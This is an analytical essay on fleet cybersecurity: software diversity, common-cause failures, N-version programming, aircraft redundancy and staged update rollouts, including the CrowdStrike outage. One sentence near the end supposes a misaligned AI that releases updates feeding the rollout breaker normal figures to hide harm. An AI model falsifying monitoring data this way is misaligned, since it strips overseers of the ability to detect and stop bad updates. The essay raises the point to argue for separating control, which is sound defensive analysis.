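Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated an attacker spreading through an office network of 2,003 computers. They compared running the same version of each program on every computer with dividing the computers among ten different versions. When each version was as likely to contain a vulnerability as the single version, and the attacker could exploit the same share of all vulnerabilities, the attacker took over almost the same number of programs in both cases. As the attacker got stronger, the damage grew smoothly in the divided network but in sudden jumps in the uniform one.

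The quality of the added versions mattered more. When they were half as likely as the single program to contain a vulnerability, the attacker took over 39% fewer programs. When they were twice as likely, the attacker took over 1.5 times as many.

In another test, the attacker had working exploits (ready-made attacks) for only two vulnerabilities in each program. Since one version in five was vulnerable, ten versions had about two vulnerabilities, and the attacker could use both. Some vulnerabilities were safe from the attacker only when there were more than ten versions, and the gains shrank as the number approached 100. No robot company will write a hundred software stacks, so fleets can't get this protection. The simulation also used an ordinary office network with an invented layout and left out insiders.

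Chen and colleagues also measured how much work an attacker has to do when a fleet is divided among different software versions. An attacker needs ten exploits for ten versions with unrelated vulnerabilities, but only five if the ten versions have five distinct vulnerabilities among them. Assuming that vulnerabilities are independent therefore overstates the attacker's work, and does so by more when the versions are of poor quality.

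A company that divides its engineers among four stacks may well build worse ones. Ethereum's developers face the same problem, and Feist concedes that developing several clients costs substantially more than developing one. In the fleet example, suppose each stack's yearly chance of falling doubles to 2% because its team is smaller. The average loss doubles to 200 machines a year, and the chance of losing at least half the fleet rises from 0.06% to 0.23%, still well below the 1% for a single stack. If harm requires losing half the fleet and the stacks are independent, each stack would have to become about 4.2 times as vulnerable before a single stack was as safe.

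The attacker may also ignore the individual stacks and attack something they share, such as a signing service. Each stack the owner adds makes that service a more attractive target, so β is no longer a fixed number. A β calculated from accidents is therefore likely to be too low for attacks.

### Traffic, factories and armed force

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, estimated how many cars an attacker would have to stop to paralyse Manhattan. Stopped cars block a road completely when they stand almost side by side. On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes. Each pair has about a 2.8% chance of standing within 14 metres of each other, which is too close for another car to pass between them. The chance that at least one pair blocks the road is therefore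 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64%.

With three stopped cars in each lane there are nine pairs, and the chance of a blockage falls to about 22%. If the cars on this road ran two software stacks instead of one, a hack would be twice as likely, but each hack would be about a third as likely to block the road, so dividing the fleet would lower the risk by roughly 30%.

In the simulation of all of Manhattan, the street network broke into disconnected pieces when more than about 13 cars were stopped per kilometre of lane. The four largest carmakers each account for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculated that stopping all the cars of one of them at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network, and stopping all the cars of two would have a more than 95% chance.

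One published recommendation is to divide connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks of equal size, a hack of one would have a less than 10% chance of paralysing the city. But an attacker would also have 20 targets. If, for illustration, each network had a 1% chance of being hacked each year, the risk of paralysis from single hacks would be up to 20 × 1% × 10%, or 2% a year, against about 1% for one network that served every connected car. Division would lower this risk only if a single hack had a less than 5% chance of paralysing the city, and we can't tell from the published figure whether it does. The case for division is stronger against an attacker determined to paralyse the whole city, who would need to hack several networks at once.

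Far fewer stopped cars can still cause local harm. About 2,500, a quarter of the fleet in the example, would leave more than 95% of Manhattan's roads open on average, but in one simulated case they blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. In San Francisco, a single stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance. Blocking a whole city may take enough cars for division to help, but so few can block a district or a fire engine that division at best leaves the average harm unchanged.

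In a factory, the threshold depends on where the owner puts each stack. On many production lines every station has to work, so losing a quarter of the arms can stop the whole line. If an owner with four plants of 2,500 arms each mixes all four stacks in every plant, any break-in stops all four plants, and the chance of a complete shutdown rises from 1% to 3.9% a year. If each plant has its own stack, a break-in stops one plant, and all four stop together only once in 100 million years, unless the failures have a common cause. But if one plant makes parts that the others need, losing it may stop them all a few days later.

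The best arrangement for cars can therefore be the opposite of the best one for factory arms. Mixing software stacks within a city keeps the number of stopped cars on each road low, but mixing them within a plant means that a break-in to any one stack can stop the plant.

The risk of an armed seizure of power depends on how many machines an attacker needs and what force can oppose them. Suppose a seizure takes 5,000 armed robots, again an invented number. In a fleet of 10,000 split evenly among four stacks, the attacker needs two stacks, so division helps. If the fleet grows to 40,000 and still has four stacks, each stack contains 10,000 robots, enough for a seizure, so the fleet is about four times as likely to be used for one as a fleet with a single stack. The owner would need nine stacks to keep each below 5,000. Even then, the chance of losing at least two is 0.34%, still about a third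 of the 1% for a single stack. An army that doubles its fleet therefore also needs more stacks to keep the same protection.

The machines that the attacker doesn't control can raise the threshold, because they can fight back. If 10,000 machines are split equally among four stacks, an attacker who controls two stacks faces an equal number of opponents, and one who controls three outnumbers the rest three to one. The chance of losing at least three independent stacks is about one in 250,000 a year, though a common cause would bring it back to 0.2%. The higher threshold assumes that the remaining machines can act. An owner who can't tell which machines the attacker controls may shut them all down, as the "1001" developers did with their terminals, and an attacker with a quarter of the fleet would then face no opposing drones.

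Dividing a fleet also helps if the owner can quickly identify the affected stack, because machines running the other stacks can keep working. Waymo had no other stack to use when California barred its cars from the freeways.

### Which numbers could be measured

The 10,000 machines, the equal shares, the 1%, the β of 0.2 and the 5,000 robots for a seizure are all invented. A vendor already knows how many machines it has and which stack each one runs. It can also list the libraries, keys and servers its stacks share. That list shows where a common cause could arise, but not how likely it is.

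Industries with long failure records can estimate β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives values for safety equipment in the petroleum industry from operating experience. Robot fleets have so far had too few failures for such an estimate. A rough substitute would be to count how many of the vulnerabilities researchers find in one software stack also appear in another.

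The 1% is harder to establish. It would take about 300 fleet-years without a break-in to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of an intruder taking over a fleet is below 1%. Ten companies with one fleet each would need 30 years to collect that much data, and by then both the software and the attackers would have changed.

Some thresholds can be estimated more quickly. Traffic engineers can simulate a blocked city and check the results against real outages such as the one in San Francisco. A plant's engineers can use the layout of their lines to work out which arms have to run. Military exercises could give a rough idea of how many armed machines a seizure would take, but that number also depends on how soldiers, police and the public would react.

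## Do different software systems fail separately?

In September 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security experts published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper on the risk of running nearly all desktop computers on Microsoft Windows. A few weeks earlier, the Blaster worm had used a single flaw in Windows to infect hundreds of thousands of machines. *CyberInsecurity* proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

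The proposal helps only if the other operating systems have different flaws. If separately written software mostly has the same flaws, the share of failures with a common cause (β) stays high no matter how an owner divides a fleet.

### Which attacks a monoculture makes worse

In October 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on this question for the US Air Force, which was about to put almost identical software on all its desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, classifies attacks by the kind of mistake the attacker uses. A configuration attack uses a mistake in how someone set up a machine, such as the default administrator password on Hookii's message server. A technology attack uses a programming or design error, such as the flaw in Universal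 Robots' controllers. A trust attack uses a wrong assumption about who can be trusted, such as DJI's assumption that a genuine customer would contact only their own vacuum.

Uniform machines are safer from configuration attacks, because experts can copy one good set-up to all of them. They are more exposed to technology attacks, because one exploit works on every machine. Trust attacks are a greater danger in a mixed network, where an intruder can break into the weakest system and use its access to other machines.

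The workshop's experts believed, without data, that configuration attacks were the most common, and the report advised the Air Force to go ahead. It also warned that attackers would turn to programming errors once the easy configuration mistakes were gone. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) therefore recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, small random differences between copies of the same program.

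Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, had also become sceptical of the 2003 proposal. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argues that one operating system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. He adds that two systems offer little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow. In a later article in ACM Queue, Geer himself called it a "head-scratching question" whether identical computers help or harm security.

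The argument for uniformity is weaker for robots than for office computers. It depends on experts getting the common set-up right, but Yarbo and Hookii each gave their whole fleet the same bad password. An office with mixed computers might have many such mistakes, but probably not the same one on every machine.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The most direct evidence on whether separate teams make different mistakes comes from N-version programming, where several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and takes the majority answer. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on one input in a million.

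*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The task came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had already exposed the unclear points in its specification. The students were told not to discuss their work with each other.

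Knight and Leveson required each program to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out mistakes the programs had in common. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong.

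Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs written at different universities still failed on some of the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed all of those tests too. If the programs had failed independently, they would usually have had no failures in common.

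Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in two or more programs. The two faults they describe as unrelated were slips, such as typing the wrong variable name. The shared faults they describe came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line and forgot that the angle at one of them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

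Even so, a second program would have helped a great deal. In the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while the average pair failed together on only 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, although independent failures would have made it about 1,900-fold. One poor program caused half of the failures, but without it the improvement would still be more than 25-fold. This suggests a β of roughly 2% to 4%, much lower than the invented 20% in the calculation for a divided fleet.

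These figures describe accidents, because the tests used random inputs. An attacker triggers a fault deliberately, so a shared fault matters even if ordinary inputs rarely trigger it. Suppose a fleet runs four of the 27 programs, and an attacker finds that one of them contains the cosine mistake that four of the programmers made. The chance that at least one of the other three has it too is about a third. β can therefore be much higher for attacks than for accidents.

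The experiment was limited because its programs had at most about 1,000 lines and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. But the programmer with the most experience of similar systems made several of the same mistakes as others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works.

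Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that the most reliable software systems fail independently. A system allowed to fail only once in a billion hours would need about 114,000 years of testing to produce one expected failure, and failures shared by two such programs would be even rarer.

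### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers never communicate. For each input *x*, it defines θ(*x*) as the share of all programmers whose programs would get that input wrong. This share is zero for most inputs but high for a few.

Suppose that a tenth of all inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures. A randomly chosen program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs. Two randomly chosen programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000, because both can fail only on the difficult tenth, where each has a 10% chance of failing. That is ten times as often as if their failures were independent, in which case they would fail together on 0.01 × 0.01, or one input in 10,000.

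In general, if *p* is the average of θ over all inputs, then

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee consider this unlikely in most applications.

They also gave an example in which a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. Reaching one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, compared with five under independence.

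If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on a given input, adding programs makes a majority vote on that input more likely to be wrong. When 60% would, a vote among three programs is wrong about 65% of the time.

Programs are less likely to fail together if different inputs are hard for different teams. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to teams that use deliberately different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of failing together. In the example above, if one method worked poorly on one tenth of the inputs and the other on a completely different tenth, the two programs would never fail together. A robotaxi that relies on cameras and one that also uses laser sensors might come closer to this than two robotaxis with the same sensors. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor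 changes in the development environment would do little to prevent shared faults.

The model assumes that both programs receive the same input. Two robots in different cities rarely do, so a shared mistake usually causes scattered accidents rather than a mass failure. But a date, a lost connection or a message sent to every machine gives the whole fleet the same input at once, and an attacker would use one of these.

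### What Airbus and Boeing do

Aircraft makers have used dissimilar programs since the 1980s, but they put them on the same aircraft rather than dividing the fleet between them. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. Knight and Leveson point out that disconnecting is enough because the crew can fly and land safely without the system.

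Computers control all the movable surfaces that steer the Airbus A320, which was certified in 1988, so the system has to keep working (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001). The aircraft has five flight-control computers, any of which can run the control software, according to *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, a university teaching note from Birkbeck. The primary and secondary computers have different processors and chips from different manufacturers, and different teams write their software in different languages. The secondary software is simpler because it provides only the critical functions. Traverse (2003) presents the use of two types of computer as a way to tolerate design errors that remain despite careful development.

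Boeing's 777 shows how hard it is to develop separate versions of the same software. Ward (1996), in *Ada / Boeing 777*, recalls a magazine article that said three teams had started writing the software in three languages, until Boeing stopped two of the projects after 18 months and made those programmers testers on the third. This account is second-hand and comes from an online discussion, but it is consistent with The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), which reports that Boeing abandoned a "conservative development strategy" to meet its delivery date and still received the final flight-control software 11 months late. The finished aircraft uses three types of processor and different compilers, but the Ada code is the same, so an error in it would be in every flight computer on board.

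Dissimilar computers also can't protect an aircraft from a bad input that they all accept. On 1 August 2005, a 777 flying on autopilot from Australia to Malaysia suffered a serious upset. Johnson and Holloway report that a software fault let the unit that measures the aircraft's motion use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The unit then passed the result to the flight computer, the autopilot and other systems. In a robot fleet, a wrong map or a false satellite position could mislead several different software stacks in the same way.

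A robot maker could put two programs on every machine, as on the A310, and have the machine stop unless they agree. If an intruder has a 1% chance per year of breaking into each program, the chance of controlling both, and so redirecting the fleet, is 0.01% if the break-ins are independent, or 0.2% with a β of 0.2. But there is a nearly 2% chance of breaking into at least one program, which is enough to stop every machine. The design therefore suits factory arms, which can usually stop safely, but not drones in the air. These figures assume that the part that compares the two programs is secure.

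### Making every copy slightly different

A computer can also vary the copies of a single program, without a second team to write another version. Many attacks exploit memory errors, in which an input too large for its reserved space overwrites nearby memory and makes the processor jump to an address the attacker has chosen. If each copy of the program arranges its memory differently, an address that works on one machine is useless on another. The software can rearrange its memory each time it starts, as Windows Vista did, or a compiler can produce a different file for each machine.

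Suppose each robot's program starts at one of 256 random positions in memory, and an attacker sends the same malicious input to 10,000 robots. The attack would work on about 39 of them, and the program would most likely crash on the other 9,961. Schneider cites a finding that such attacks typically stop after two to four instructions. Modern 64-bit processors allow many millions of positions, so the attack would probably not work on any of the robots. With automated diversity, an attempt to redirect the fleet stops it instead, which is usually a smaller disaster on the ground but not in the air.

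The protection weakens if the robot restarts automatically, because the attacker then gets another guess. With 256 positions, a new arrangement after each crash and one attempt per minute, an attacker would control half the fleet after about three hours. The attacker may also learn the arrangement from a crash report. The method doesn't cover programs written in interpreted languages such as Python, which many robot developers use.

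Rearranging memory does not protect against a stolen password, a false command from the backend, or a harmful update with a valid signature, because every copy still behaves as programmed. It would not have protected DJI's vacuums or Yarbo's mowers. It also does not remove a mistake in a shared AI model, since each copy still performs the same calculation.

Creating the differences in the compiler makes other protections harder to use. The vendor has to sign a separate file for each robot, and an outside laboratory can reproduce a file only if it knows the random choices the compiler made. Shuffling the program's memory layout at startup avoids both problems, because every robot receives the same file.

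Identical copies of a program can even help defend each other. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that the copies share the work of watching for flaws and attacks, and warn the others when they find one. If close monitoring slows a robot down, 10,000 robots could each watch 1% of the code, so that 100 robots watch each part. If the fleet were split evenly across four unrelated software stacks, only 25 robots would watch each part.

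### What rival robots have in common

Robots from rival companies may share many components. In August 2025, Nvidia named Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Figure as early users of its Jetson Thor robot computer, and Unitree's G1 EDU uses an older Jetson. Many robot computers run Linux, and BlackBerry says its QNX operating system is in more than 250 million vehicles. Developers often connect a robot's programs with ROS 2, an open-source middleware, and many small drones fly with one of two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot.

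ROS 2 normally passes messages using a standard called DDS, and several companies offer their own implementations of it. In November 2021 CISA published flaws that researchers had found in six of them. Four of the six let an attacker make a machine flood others with unwanted traffic. A robot maker that ran half its fleet on one of these four and half on another would have had the same weakness in both halves.

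Also in 2021, Microsoft reported more than 25 memory flaws in operating systems and software libraries for small devices. The programmers had failed to check whether a requested block of memory was too large for the computer to represent, much as the students had forgotten the same special case in geometry. The affected systems included NuttX, which PX4 uses on many drones. BlackBerry later confirmed that older versions of QNX also had the flaw.

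Companies also rent their servers from the same few cloud providers. In November 2020, an outage at Amazon Web Services left Roomba owners unable to control their vacuums through the app. A rival product hosted in the same data centres would probably have lost its backend at the same time, even if the two products shared no code.

Replacing each of these parts would be expensive, and the replacement might contain the same mistake. Giving each stack its own signing keys, backend and staff accounts is more realistic, and is possible even if all the stacks run Linux.

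### AI writes the code and looks for the flaws

N-version programming remained rare partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Cheap versions of a program are useful only if they contain different mistakes. Asking one language model for four programs is rather like giving the same programmer the task four times. In a 2025 study, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues examined prompts that had led language models to recommend software packages that don't exist. When they repeated each prompt ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker who registers one of these names could get malicious code into many separate projects. Using models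 from several companies should help, but models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

These studies concern invented package names and test questions, so they don't measure how often two complete AI-written robot stacks would share a flaw. Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with language models writing the programs would be a much better test, and it would now be inexpensive. Asking each model to use a different algorithm and programming language would also show whether deliberate variety prevents more shared flaws than variety that arises by chance.

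AI may also weaken the protection that diversity gives by making attacks cheaper. Part of the benefit of four stacks is that an attacker has to find a flaw in each one. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and 18 that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $150 per task. An attacker with such tools can examine all four stacks at the same time.

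Whether dividing the fleet still helps depends on how secure each stack is. In the earlier example of four independent stacks, where harm required half the fleet, division cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.06%. If each stack had a 10% chance of being breached, division would cut the risk only from 10% to 5.2%. Above about 23%, division would increase the risk, because the divided fleet would be more likely to lose at least half its machines than the uniform fleet would be to lose all of them.

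Vendors can use the same tools, as Buterin expects, and the contest's systems also repaired 43 of the planted flaws. This may cancel out the attacker's advantage for cars that take over-the-air updates, but it is less likely to in factories, which are slow to install repairs.

### Who pays for the second stack?

A vendor that divides its fleet among four software stacks has roughly four times as much code to secure, unless the stacks share parts. AI reduces the cost of writing that code more than the cost of testing it on real robots, which still takes time and hardware.

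Repairs take longer when all the stacks share a flaw. If one team repaired four stacks in turn, and each repair took the eight weeks that Waymo needed for its school-bus fix, the last cars would get the fix after 32 weeks. Attackers could study the first repair to identify the flaw while the other stacks were still vulnerable.

Rare faults also take longer to show up when only a quarter of the machines run each stack. A large robotaxi company can probably accept the delay, but a maker with 200 robots would have only 50 on each stack and might not see a serious fault for months.

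Small makers can follow the example of Airbus's secondary computers at lower cost by adding a separate, simple program that can only bring the machine to a safe place and stop it. This program needs far less code than a second complete software stack, but it would not keep the fleet working after a failure. An intruder who controls the vendor's update service could also replace it, unless the machine blocks changes to that program over the network.

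## Would releasing updates in stages stop a bad one?

A vendor that can't afford a second software stack can still avoid updating every machine at once. In a staged rollout, it sends an update to a small share of the machines first and to the rest in later waves. Until the last wave, a bad update can harm only the machines that already have it.

### How the stages work

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by CISA, its Australian counterpart and the FBI, gives the usual order of stages. A maker with 10,000 delivery robots, for example, would first install the new version on robots at its own sites, where its staff use them in normal work. It would then update a test group of, say, 100 robots used by customers. Engineers call these canaries, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas.

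The maker now waits and watches measures it chose beforehand, such as crashes, collisions and calls for help. If one of them passes a set limit, an automatic breaker halts the release and the 100 robots return to the old version. Otherwise, the update goes to 1,000 robots and, after another wait, to the remaining 8,900.

A robot that won't start can't report its own crash, so the maker has to treat a missing report as a possible fault. It may also be unable to download anything, so it needs a copy of the old version on board. The guide suggests designing systems that can switch off a faulty function and keep running, which would suit a drone that can't reinstall software in the air.

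### The file that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows on company computers. By 2024 the company was releasing new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). But the company also sent out small data files containing rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. Because attackers change their methods quickly, these files went to all customers at once.

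CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to version 7.11 of the program, which became generally available on 28 February 2024. That version introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule in the tests, and the first four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

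On 19 July, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required specific content in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved that rule because the checker was also written to expect 21 values. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That averages about 109,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. Someone had to repair each of the others by hand, and the number of Falcon installations online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

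*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. The researchers matched 239 of the failed services to patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. The internet scans can't prove that CrowdStrike caused each failure. But one kind of server for patient records failed to respond 128 times on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six times a day in the two weeks before, so coincidence can explain very little of the increase. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

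Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights because of the CrowdStrike outage and sued the company. A judge allowed much of the case to go ahead, citing Delta's claim that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta's claim remains an allegation, and the case was still running in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

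The allegation is plausible, since computers crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of routine notification. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A first group of 1,000 would probably have revealed the fault.

However, the faulty code had itself passed through a staged rollout. It was part of version 7.11, which went to staff and early adopters before everyone else. The code then sat dormant on customers' computers for 142 days until the July data file triggered it.

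CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made Falcon check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests for every field. New rules now go to a test group and then to successively larger waves, with a wait after each. Customers can choose when and where to receive them. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), Falcon can also detect when a computer keeps crashing and automatically switch it into a safe mode, and customers can keep critical machines on a fixed version of the rules. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include how often the new stages have stopped a bad file.

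### What a test group can detect

Suppose a fault appears on average once per 100 machine-days, which means about once a day among 100 robots. The chance that a test group of *n* robots shows it at least once in *t* days is

P = 1 − e^(−*nt*/100).

If a fault has an independent 1% chance of appearing in each robot each day, a first stage of 100 robots has a 63% chance of showing it at least once within a day and a 99.9% chance within a week. These chances fall quickly if the fault is rarer, and malicious code set to activate on a later date shows no symptoms until then.

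| Type of fault | 100 robots, one day | 100 robots, one week | 1,000 robots, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 100 machine-days | 63% | 99.9% | Practically certain |
| Once per 10,000 machine-days | 1% | 7% | 95% |
| Dormant payload, triggered after the test | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the whole fleet of 10,000 robots, the fault in the second row would appear about once a day.

These are the chances that the fault occurs, but the maker still has to distinguish it from ordinary breakdowns. Suppose robots also break down for other reasons twice per 100 machine-days. In a week, the 100 robots would average about 14 breakdowns with a good update and 21 with the faulty one, but the actual numbers would vary by chance. A breaker that trips at 20 breakdowns would stop the faulty update only 62% of the time, and it would also stop a good one 8% of the time. With 400 robots and a limit of 70, it would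 stop the faulty update about 94% of the time and a good one about 4% of the time. The 99.9% therefore applies only to faults as easy to recognise as CrowdStrike's.

An attacker who knows that the maker waits two weeks between stages can set a payload to activate in the third week. The altered SolarWinds software ran on customers' systems for months before anyone noticed it, so an ordinary waiting period would not have helped.

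### Situations the test group never meets

A test group can also miss an accidental fault if its machines don't encounter the situation that triggers it. Some Waymo cars had apparently been running the faulty school-bus update for weeks before the first known case of one passing a stopped bus. Those cars may have met few buses with flashing lights, or may have passed some without anyone reporting it.

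It also matters which machines get the update first. If 1% of the fleet has an older camera, a random test group of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of those machines. CISA advises vendors to cover differences in hardware, firmware and geography, which usually means choosing the test group deliberately.

Some faults appear only when many machines have the update. In the earlier example of a robotaxi company, 1,000 cars sent 200 requests an hour to remote staff who could answer 300. Suppose an update makes each car ask for help twice as often. Ten test cars would send four requests an hour instead of two, and staff would probably not notice. The whole fleet would send 400, more than staff could answer, and cars would queue in the road. To catch this during testing, the maker has to measure how often each test car asks for help and calculate the total for the whole fleet.

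### Settings, maps and model weights

Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare exempted data files from staged release. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025, the first lasting about two hours and ten minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). The company was already releasing its software in stages, but a change to a setting caused each outage, and Cloudflare says such changes reached its entire network within seconds. It concedes that it rarely needs that speed.

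Cloudflare then began a programme to release settings in the same stages as software. The programme caused another outage on 20 February 2026, through a change meant to replace a risky manual task with an automatic one (Cloudflare, 2026). On 1 May the company declared the work complete, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026). Adding stages later is itself a large change that can fail.

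Robot makers are also tempted to send a new map or following distance straight to every machine, and sometimes they are right to. After one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo used map changes to restrict its whole fleet the same day. A week of testing would have left thousands of cars exposed. An instruction to avoid certain roads is less likely to cause a crash than one to drive closer to other cars, so a maker could reasonably skip the stages for changes that only make its machines more cautious. But even those changes can go wrong, because an overly cautious fleet may stop in the road.

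New model weights probably need more time at each stage than ordinary code. A programming error often crashes the machine, and crashes are easy to count. A faulty retrained model is more likely to make slightly worse decisions than to crash the machine, so an automatic halt to the rollout will trigger only if the maker measures those decisions as well as crashes.

### An intruder can change the waves

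The vendor's servers control the stages of a release. In Uptane, a stage is a list of vehicles to which the director, the server that assigns updates, has assigned a file. An intruder who controls the director can send a file to every car in the first hour, provided the cars accept the file's signature. The intruder could also send the test group a harmless version and everyone else the harmful one.

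Releasing updates in stages works against mistakes because the person who made the mistake also wants to find it. But stages can stop an attacker only if someone else controls them. An automatic breaker that halts bad rollouts gives no protection from an intruder if it runs on the same servers that release the updates, because the intruder can feed it normal figures. A misaligned AI system could do the same if the vendor let it both release updates and judge how they were doing.

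### The cost of waiting

Many updates fix security flaws, and machines in the last wave stay vulnerable while the first wave tests the fix. The first wave also helps attackers, who CISA's guide warns can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. An attacker may need only one robot from the test group to get the new file.

Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner. Google researchers found that the average time from the release of a repair to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the repair was released. When that happens, each day of delay in installing the repair prolongs an attack that is already under way.

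The average includes only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. Rapid7 sells security services, and its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. It reports that attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed flaws. Flaws that reached CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities did so in a median of 5 days, down from 8.5. None of these figures is specific to robots, and Help Net Security reports that attackers increasingly prefer network equipment.

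AI tools probably speed up attacks further. Rapid7 names AI as one of several causes of the speedup, but its counts cover attacks of every kind. The AI Cyber Challenge showed how cheaply automated systems can find flaws in real software. Finding a flaw by comparing a repaired file with the old one should be easier than searching a whole program, because the differences show where to look. The contest didn't test attacks on newly repaired products, so it gives only a rough idea of the danger.

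Waiting a week to test an update is worthwhile if a faulty update is a greater danger than an attack during that week. Suppose one update in 100 contains a fault that would stop the fleet, and the test group would catch it. If an attack would do as much harm as the fault, waiting is safer when the chance of an attack that week is below 1%. For most flaws the chance should be well below 1%, since attackers exploit fewer than one flaw in 100 anywhere. If an attacker could redirect the fleet and do ten times as much harm as the fault, waiting is safer only when the chance of an attack is below 0.1%. If attackers are already using the flaw against similar robots, the maker should hurry.

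Even an urgent update can go to a test group first. A fault that stops every machine at startup shows up within minutes, so an hour of testing on 100 robots would catch the worst accidents with almost no loss of security. The danger is that staff get used to calling updates urgent, because an intruder would certainly call a harmful one urgent too.

### What car and robot makers disclose

Car and robot makers usually disclose less about their staged releases than CrowdStrike now does. The clearest information comes from Waymo's recall filings. Waymo released its school-bus repair in stages over 12 days. If the cars received it at an even pace, the average car drove with a known fault for about six days after the first car was repaired. That figure doesn't show how many cars were in the first wave, how long Waymo watched them, or what would have halted the release.

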